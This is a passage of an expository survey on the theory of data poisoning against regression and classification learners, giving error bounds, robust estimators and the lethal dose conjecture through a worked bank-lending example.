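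These rates assume that records are reasonably common everywhere in the space. If records can be arbitrarily rare in some region, the attacker can falsify all the records in it, and the bound on the worst error becomes trivial. An unusual applicant may therefore have no useful guarantee. The rates also worsen quickly as features are added. With ten features instead of two, the error is about 0.3 without an attack and 0.5 with 1,000 false labels.

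### Repairing the damage from the surroundings

A concentrated attack leaves a tall spike in the estimate, but f cannot have such a spike if its slope is at most L. Zhao and Wan therefore compute the estimate everywhere, then replace it with the closest function whose slope in each direction is at most L. The closest function is the one with the smallest total absolute difference from the estimate, which in one dimension is the area between the two curves.

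For example, suppose f is zero everywhere, L is 1, and an attack has raised the estimate to 3 on an interval of width 0.1. The closest permitted function is a tent 0.2 wide and 0.1 high, so the correction cuts the error at the centre from 3 to 0.1 but adds small errors on either side. A squared difference would penalise the distance from the top of the spike more heavily, so the corrected function would rise higher. Ordinary smoothing would blur the estimate everywhere, including where it was already right.

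The correction brings the average squared error close to the best possible rate. With two features and 10,000 false labels among 1,000,000, it reduces this error from about 0.01 to about 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms. It doesn't improve the rate for the largest error at any point, which was already close to the best possible, but Zhao and Wan prove that it never increases that error. They find the corrected function on a grid of points, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. The bank also has to know L.

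In one simulation, Zhao and Wan drew 10,000 inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and used a bandwidth of 0.05, so about 1,000 records lay within that distance of most points. With 250 false labels around each of two points, the Huber estimate stayed close to the true curve. With 1,000 around each, the estimate had a large spike at each point, which the correction removed.

They also tested the estimators on five real datasets, scaling all values to between 0 and 1 and altering about 10% of the training labels. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data under a concentrated attack. The second column gives the error of kernel regression on clean data.

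| Data | No attack | Kernel regression | Trimmed mean | Huber estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.132 | 1.401 | 0.927 | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| Abalone | 0.101 | 1.306 | 0.605 | 0.278 | 0.270 |
| Red wine | 0.132 | 1.434 | 0.433 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| White wine | 0.141 | 1.244 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.196 |
| Liver disorders | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.205 |

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest labels, so it works poorly when the attack is concentrated and the share of false labels differs from place to place. When the false labels were scattered at random, the corrected estimate was never more than 0.03 worse than kernel regression on clean data.

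Most of the improvement in the table comes from the Huber loss. The correction reduced the error by a further 3% to 13% on four datasets and slightly increased it on the fifth, a much smaller benefit than one might expect from the simulation. On the car data, even the corrected estimate did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

### When the attacker is confined to a known radius

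The correction has to work even when the location of the damage is unknown, but a bank facing a confined attacker does know the location. No published paper appears to state the resulting bound, but it follows in a few steps. Suppose N(x) is a ball of radius r around x, the bank knows r, and all the original records outside the ball are intact.

1. The bank discards every record in N(x), as it did for classification.
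2. It averages the labels in a thin ring just outside N(x). These records are honest and lie about r from x, so their average losses differ from f(x) by at most about Lr.
3. If the ring holds enough records, the noise largely averages out.

The error is therefore of order r + n^(−1/(d+2)), where the second term is the error that remains without an attack. It does not depend on how many records in N(x) are false.

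No method can do better in the worst case. Suppose two functions are both zero outside N(x), but inside it one rises in a cone to Lr at x and the other falls in a cone to −Lr. An attacker who can relabel every record in N(x) replaces the labels there with noise around zero. The bank then receives the same kind of data in both cases, so any estimate at x is wrong by at least Lr in one of them.

About nr^(d+1) false labels are enough to cause an error of order r, by the same argument that Zhao and Wan use to hide their cone. With 1,000,000 records, two features and r = 0.05, that is 125 of the roughly 2,500 records in N(x). The table compares the two attackers, again with all constants set to one.

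| False labels | Error if they can be anywhere | Error if all lie within 0.05 of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

In the last two rows, the confined attacker must insert records, because N(x) does not hold that many to relabel.

Once the attacker has more than about 125 false labels, the guarantee depends on the radius, not the budget. This is useful to a bank that can limit where an attacker places false labels but not how many. But confinement helps only if r is smaller than (b/n)^(1/(d+1)). If r were 0.2 and the attacker had 1,000 false labels, the bank would do better to keep the records in N(x) and use the Huber estimate with a bandwidth of 0.1.

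The attacker's budget matters again if the attacker can overwrite records outside N(x). Removing 1,000 honest records would empty the ring between 0.05 and 0.059 and raise the error to about 0.06.

A thin ring is also risky if the bank has underestimated r. The ring between 0.05 and 0.06 holds about 1,100 records, so an attacker who can reach it could falsify 1,000 of them. A wider ring would leave more uncorrupted labels to outweigh the false ones, but would increase the error when r is right. The bank should use the Huber loss with either ring, since a plain average fails with a single false label.

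The actual data often allow a tighter bound than Lr. In the earlier example, the bank had to abstain on an applicant with a score of 5 when it discarded scores from 4 to 6. Suppose the average loss changes by at most 2 per point of score, and the honest records show an average loss of 9 at a score of 4 and 7 at a score of 6. The applicant's expected loss must then be between 7 and 11 based on the first average, and between 5 and 9 based on the second. It therefore lies between 7 and 9, so an estimate of 8 is wrong by at most 1.

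If both averages had been 8, the expected loss could be anywhere from 6 to 10. The bound is weakest when the surrounding values are flat, because the slope limit then allows the largest hidden rise or fall.

### Smoother functions

A Lipschitz function can have sharp corners, like the tip of a cone. If the bank can assume that f bends only gradually, it can infer more from the surrounding data. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, study this case for inputs on a line. They use a standard method, the cubic smoothing spline, which chooses the function g that minimises

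(1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ g″(x)² dx.

The first term measures how badly g fits the labels, and the second penalises bending. A larger λ gives a smoother curve.

The spline uses the same squared loss that made kernel regression so fragile, yet Moradi and colleagues prove that its worst-point error goes to zero as n grows, provided that b shrinks as a share of n. They assume that every false label lies between −M and M, the same limits as the true function, because the defender could easily spot more extreme values. The false labels can then shift the curve at any point by at most about bM/(nλ^(1/4)), which the defender can reduce by increasing λ. Capping the labels protects kernel regression in a similar way, with h in place of λ^(1/4), so the limit on the labels explains much of why the spline is less fragile than kernel regression without a cap.

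With the best choice of λ, the worst-point error is of order (b/n)^(3/5) once b exceeds about √n. For b = 10,000 false labels among n = 1,000,000, that is about 0.06, compared with 0.1 for Lipschitz functions on a line. When b is below about √n, the attack does not change the rate. In simulations of random and concentrated attacks, the error fell at about the predicted rates as n grew.

If the attacker can alter a fixed share of the labels, such as 1%, no estimator can guarantee that its error will go to zero as the defender collects more data. This is because the attacker can always hide a bump of a certain size in the function being estimated, however large the dataset.

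Moradi and colleagues' lower bound is only of order b/n, which is smaller than the spline's error, but a different bump seems to close the gap. If the integral of f″² has a fixed upper limit, a bump of width r can have a height of order r^(3/2). Hiding it in the noise takes about n × r × r^(3/2) false labels, so a budget of b allows a width of about (b/n)^(2/5) and a height of about (b/n)^(3/5). That height matches the spline's rate, so no other method could do much better at the worst point.

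*Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) applies the spline to a system in which a central computer divides work among n others, up to b of which may return false results. The central computer chooses the inputs along a smooth curve, so neighbouring machines should return similar answers. This choice creates part of the smoothness that a bank would have to assume. The central computer then fits a spline to all the results without trying to identify the false ones. The squared error is at most of order (b/n)^(6/5), so the error is again at most of order (b/n)^(3/5).

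Smoothness also helps against a confined attacker. Suppose the integral of f″² is at most 1, and the honest records determine f accurately at both edges of N(x). The bank can predict f(x) by drawing a straight line between these two values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most r^(3/2)/√6. For r = 0.05, this is about 0.005, a tenth of the bound for Lipschitz functions.

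## When is no guarantee possible?

In regression, the attacker's power came from making the data look the same whichever of two functions was true. The same argument limits what can be guaranteed in classification, where the learner must choose one label and cannot answer halfway between the two.

### Two true functions, one dataset

Suppose N(x) holds 50 of the bank's records, and the bank cannot rule out either of two candidates for the true function. Everyone in N(x) defaults under one candidate and repays under the other. The two candidates are identical outside N(x).

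If the first function is true, the attacker relabels 25 of the 50 defaults as repayments. If the second is true, the same 50 records are all repayments, and the attacker relabels the other 25 as defaults. The bank receives the same data in both cases, so any prediction it makes at x is wrong in one of them. Predicting at random does not help, because a bank that predicts default with probability p errs with probability 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, and one of these is at least a half.

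A majority vote withstands 24 relabellings here, so no other method can guarantee more unless it makes further assumptions. A confined attacker who can only insert records needs 50 changes, one mislabelled copy of each honest record. An attacker who can only delete records also needs 50, because deletion cannot reverse a unanimous vote, but an empty neighbourhood looks the same under both functions.

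The attack fails if the bank can exclude one of the functions in advance. The threshold rule allowed this for the applicant with a score of 2, but not for the one with a score of 5.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this way of proving negative results as a standard technique, called the method of induced distributions. Let U and V be two distributions over labelled examples, and let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, calculate that an attacker can make n examples from U look exactly like n examples from V by changing δn of them on average.

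If U and V differ only inside N(x), the attacker can turn a dataset drawn from U into one drawn from V with swaps inside N(x). Using a standard way of matching two distributions, the attacker keeps every example that is at least as likely under V as under U and replaces some of the others with examples that are more likely under V. The removed examples and their replacements all lie where the distributions differ, which is inside N(x). In the bank's case, N(x) holds 0.5% of the data and the two functions disagree about all of it, so δ is 0.5% and turning one dataset into the other takes about 50 changes. The attacker needs only about 25, because that many changes to each dataset can make the two identical.

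### The best possible error rate

How often an attacker can succeed against a random target input depends on the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can label one applicant either way, but it cannot predict repayment for a low score and default for a higher one, so thresholds have d = 1. Linear classifiers with three features, such as income, debt and years in work, have d = 4. A class that can label each of 200 groups independently has d = 200.

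Suppose an attacker can replace a share η of the training set. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the class fits the distribution perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dη. If no classifier in the class fits perfectly, some error is unavoidable even without an attack. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that in this case the attack adds error of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, to the best classifier's error.

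With d = 4 and η = 0.01%, dη is 0.04% and √(dη) is 2%. These figures show how the error grows, but not its actual size. In the first case, the proofs place the optimal error between dη/32 and 42dη, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

A learner with n clean examples can achieve an error of order d/n when some classifier fits perfectly, and an extra error of order √(d/n) otherwise. Replacing n with 1/η gives the two rates under attack, so an attacker who controls a share η of the data leaves the learner roughly as well off as if it had only 1/η clean examples. If 30 of 10,000 records are false, that is about 333 clean examples.

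Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share of it stays the same. Chornomaz and colleagues show that, for every learner, there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an extra error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

Hanneke and colleagues achieve the rate dη with a vote like that of Deep Partition Aggregation, splitting the data into about 7ηn parts. The bank would use 210 parts of about 48 records each. The attacker's 30 changes can affect at most 30 of the 210 models, or one seventh. If fewer than a sixth of the models would be wrong about x without an attack, fewer than a third are wrong under attack, and the vote is still right.

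A vote of linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. If the learner must produce a single linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues can guarantee only an error of order d³η. They leave open whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

### Why randomness helps

The method above is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same classifier. This is good enough when some classifier fits perfectly, but it can fail badly when none does.

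Suppose all 10,000 of the bank's past borrowers have identical features, and each defaulted with probability one half. The next applicant also has these features, so no method can be right more than half the time. The bank predicts by majority vote. The number of defaults will almost always be within 200 of 5,000, so an attacker who can relabel slightly more than 200 records, about 2%, can decide which label has the majority. The attacker knows whether the applicant will repay and makes the wrong label the majority. The bank is then wrong about almost every applicant, whereas a coin toss would be right about half the time.

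Another deterministic rule would have the same weakness at some default rate. Hanneke and colleagues prove this as follows.

1. The rule must predict default when every record shows default, and repayment when every record shows repayment. Otherwise, it fails without an attack.
2. As the true default rate goes from 0 to 100%, the probability that the rule predicts default changes continuously from 0 to 1. At some rate it equals one half.
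3. At that rate, a theorem by the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that almost every dataset is within about √(n ln n) changes of one that leads to a prediction of default, and also of one that leads to a prediction of repayment.

For 10,000 records, about 315 changes (3.2% of the data) are enough for this attack. For 1,000,000 records, the share falls to 0.4%, so collecting more data makes the attack easier for someone who can change a fixed share of the data.

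The adversary in this game chooses the default rate, so it can choose one at which the bank's rule is undecided. A real bank may be in less danger. If only 5% of borrowers default, an attacker must change about 4,500 of 10,000 records to overturn a majority vote.

Sampling records at random limits the damage even when the default rate is one half. Suppose the bank draws 51 of the 10,000 records at random and predicts the majority label among them. After 200 relabellings, about 52% of all the records have the label the attacker wants, but on average only one of the 51 has been relabelled. The bank now makes the wrong prediction about 61% of the time, 11 percentage points more than is unavoidable. Drawing fewer records would weaken the attack further, but the bank would then make more mistakes when the default rate is not one half. Chornomaz and colleagues show that drawing about 1/η records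 balances the two effects and keeps the extra error to the order of √η.

For a larger class of classifiers, the learner chooses a classifier h with probability proportional to exp(−tL(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong and t controls how strongly the learner favours accurate classifiers. Changing a share η of the examples moves each L(h) by at most η, so it changes the probability of choosing any classifier by a factor of at most e^(2tη). The same method is common in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list using a random sample small enough that it probably contains no false examples.

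The bank can make its random choice public. Suppose it publishes a random number r between 0 and 1, and predicts default if r is below the probability that a random draw of 51 records would have a majority of defaults. With 200 changes, the attacker can move this probability anywhere between about 39% and 61%. If r lies outside that range, the attacker cannot change the prediction. The bank's error rate is still about 61%, the same as when the random choice was secret.

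This holds even though a learner with a known r is deterministic. The adversary had to choose the default rate before the bank drew r, so it could not pick a rate at which that particular r would leave the bank undecided.

### Does the worst attack reach beyond the neighbourhood?

An attacker can force these error rates even when it can replace only certain records, as Hanneke and colleagues show in their proof that no learner can do better than order dη. For d of at least 2, the proof works as follows.

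1. The adversary picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One is common, and each of the others has a probability of only η/2.
2. A fair coin decides the label of each input, so the labels of the other inputs carry no information about the label of x.
3. If x is one of the rare inputs, the training set contains ηn/2 copies of it on average. At least half the time, the attacker's budget of ηn changes is enough to relabel them all.
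4. The attacker gives all the copies whichever label does more to make the learner err.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, the attacker can change 30, and there are 100 rare kinds of borrower, each making up 0.15% of applicants. Each rare kind has about 15 records, so the attacker can almost always relabel all the records of the applicant's kind. The bank can then do no better than a coin toss on the rare kinds. These make up 15% of applicants, so the lower bound on the bank's error rate across all applicants is 7.5%, or very slightly less.

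This attacker relabels only exact copies of x, so it is confined to any neighbourhood that contains x. Knowing this, or seeing the applicant before training, would not help the bank. A classifier gives an answer for every possible input, so the proof already covers learners with a special rule for each x. One such learner ignores every record identical to x, but this leaves the bank with nothing to base its prediction on.

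Chornomaz and colleagues prove their lower bound for an attacker who alters the data distribution instead of individual records. The altered distribution has the same inputs in the same proportions, and only the frequency of each label at the target x changes. Because the distribution of inputs is fixed, an attacker can produce this change by relabelling copies of x, although the paper does not state this step explicitly.

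The matching upper bounds hold against attackers who can replace records anywhere, so they also hold against attackers confined to N(x). Confining the attacker therefore does not improve the optimal worst-case rates, which remain of order dη and, up to logarithmic factors, √(dη).

This conclusion applies only to the worst distribution for each class, and the constants could differ between the two attackers. The construction also relies on repeated inputs. If no two records were identical, an attacker who could relabel only exact copies of x would have nothing to change.

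Confining the attack to the neighbourhood of x can improve the guarantee only if the label at x is related to the labels of distant records. The proofs rule out such a relationship by choosing the labels, or their probabilities, independently. If a bank can justify assuming a threshold rule or a limit on how quickly losses change, the labels are related, and its guarantee can be much better than the worst case.

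### Learners that decide group by group

Some learners ignore distant records, even informative ones. Jagielski and colleagues call a learner locally dependent if its label for a group depends only on the labels of the training records in that group. They prove that if such a learner also minimises its mistakes, and its n training records fall into k groups, an attacker can defeat it on at least one group by inserting at most n/k records.

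The attacker finds the smallest group, which has at most n/k records, and inserts a second copy of each record with the opposite label. Every record in the group now appears with both labels, so the learner cannot distinguish the true labels from the false ones. The bank has 10,000 records in 200 groups, so the attacker never needs more than 50 insertions.

An attacker may need far fewer insertions if the groups differ in size. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 records and five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. The general bound allows for 200 insertions, but 20 are enough with a probability of more than 99%, because a random sample will rarely contain more than 20 members of that group.

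Gupta and colleagues use the label-flip theorem from *Fragile Giants* to extend this result to any group. In their proof, the attacker flips a group's labels until just over half are false, and the learner then gives every member the wrong label.

Gupta and colleagues measure how far a learner departs from this behaviour by δ, which here is the largest difference between its predictions at one input and its predictions across that input's group. The theorem covers only δ = 0. They expect learners with a small δ to be vulnerable for the same reason, but do not prove it.

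Rare groups are the most exposed under these theorems because the number of changes an attacker needs is proportional to the group's size. The rare inputs in Hanneke and colleagues' construction are vulnerable for the same reason.

A learner cannot easily avoid this by giving rare records less weight. Vitaly Feldman, whom Gupta and colleagues cite, showed that when data contain many small groups, a learner has to memorise rare examples to minimise its error. Some groups may have only one record in the training set. A bank could ignore that record so that a single false label cannot mislead it, but it would then make more mistakes about unusual applicants even when nobody has attacked the data.

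The theorems do not apply to learners that rely partly on records from other groups, as the networks in the experiments on small groups seemed to do. But when those records contain no information about the group in question, using them does not help, and the two-function argument applies to every learner.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang and colleagues state the lethal dose conjecture for a single target x. Let s be the smallest number of random clean examples from which some learner can predict the most likely label of x with a chosen reliability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker who makes about n/s changes on average to a training set of n examples can make any learner give x the right label no more often than random guessing would. (Wang and colleagues write n for s and N for n.)

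The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data. A bank that approves everyone, whatever its records show, is right about an applicant who will repay, and no false record can change its prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only learners for which exchanging two labels in the training data exchanges them in the predictions too.

n/s is plausible because if one record in every s is false, a random sample of s records will contain one false record on average. A defender can also tolerate roughly n/s false records. Suppose 20 random records are enough to predict an applicant's outcome with 80% reliability. The bank can split its 10,000 records into 500 parts of 20, train a model on each, and expect about 400 correct votes and 100 wrong ones. The attacker then has to change about 150 models to overturn the vote, which is of the same order as n/s = 500.

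If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how they augmented the individual models' training images, for example with altered copies. This doubled the method's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images, with no loss of accuracy. They also built a learner from the nearest-neighbour method that had outperformed Deep Partition Aggregation in earlier tests. With this learner, Deep Partition Aggregation was about as robust as that method.

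Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture's scaling in several cases:

- In *instance memorisation*, there are M equally common inputs, and the label of one says nothing about the label of another. A learner needs on the order of M examples to predict x, and an attacker needs to change a share of about 1/M of the data.
- In *bijection uncovering*, there are k equally common inputs and k labels, and each input has a different label. A learner needs on the order of k examples, and an attacker needs to change a share of about 1/k.
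- In *isotropic Gaussian classification*, the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

They also argue more generally that telling two distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, where δ is again the total variation distance between them, while an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing a share δ of the data. This supports the conjecture when about 1/δ examples are enough for a learner to distinguish them, but the learner may need many more.

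Noisy labels are one such case, and a short calculation suggests that the conjecture's scaling fails for them. Suppose the bank has 1,000,000 records with identical features, and 51% of such borrowers default. A learner needs about 4,100 random records to identify the more common label with 90% reliability, so n/s is about 240. But defaults outnumber non-defaults by about 20,000 in the full data, so overturning a majority vote among all the records takes about 10,000 relabellings. With enough data, the gap between this number and n/s grows without limit as the default rate approaches one half. The conjecture is therefore a better guide when similar inputs nearly always have the same label.

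### When only some records are informative

Suppose only a share γ of the records is informative about x, and a learner needs s₀ of those to predict x's label. The learner then has to draw about s₀/γ records at random, and the conjectured tolerance is γn/s₀, the number of informative records divided by the number the learner needs. If only the 50 records in N(x) are informative, the tolerance is on the order of 50 when the learner needs one of them and on the order of 10 when it needs five. Adding 90,000 records about other kinds of borrower doesn't change either figure.

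The conjecture concerns an attacker who can change any record, so its implications for a confined attacker depend on where the informative records lie. In instance memorisation, they are all copies of x. The attacker can relabel every copy without changing any other record, so confinement makes no difference.

Bijection uncovering is very different. Suppose the bank wants to predict which repayment plan a new applicant will take. There are ten kinds of borrower and ten plans, all borrowers of the same kind take the same plan, and no two kinds share a plan. The bank has 1,000 records of each kind. An unrestricted attacker can swap the plans of the applicant's kind and one other kind by relabelling 2,000 records. The result looks exactly like honest data in which those two kinds really took each other's plans.

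An attacker who can change only the records of the applicant's own kind can never succeed, however many it changes, although an unrestricted attacker needs to change no more than a fifth of the data. Even if all 1,000 records of the applicant's kind show a false plan, the other nine kinds still account for nine of the plans, so the applicant must take the tenth. The bank can discard every record of the applicant's kind and still be certain of the answer.

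The protection disappears if the attacker can overwrite records from other kinds. With 1,000 changes, the attacker can replace all the records of a second kind with false records of the applicant's kind that show the second kind's plan. The bank then has 1,000 records of the applicant's kind for each of the two plans, and none of the second kind. It cannot tell which plan is correct, because the attacker could have produced exactly the same data with the same number of changes if the two kinds' plans had been swapped.
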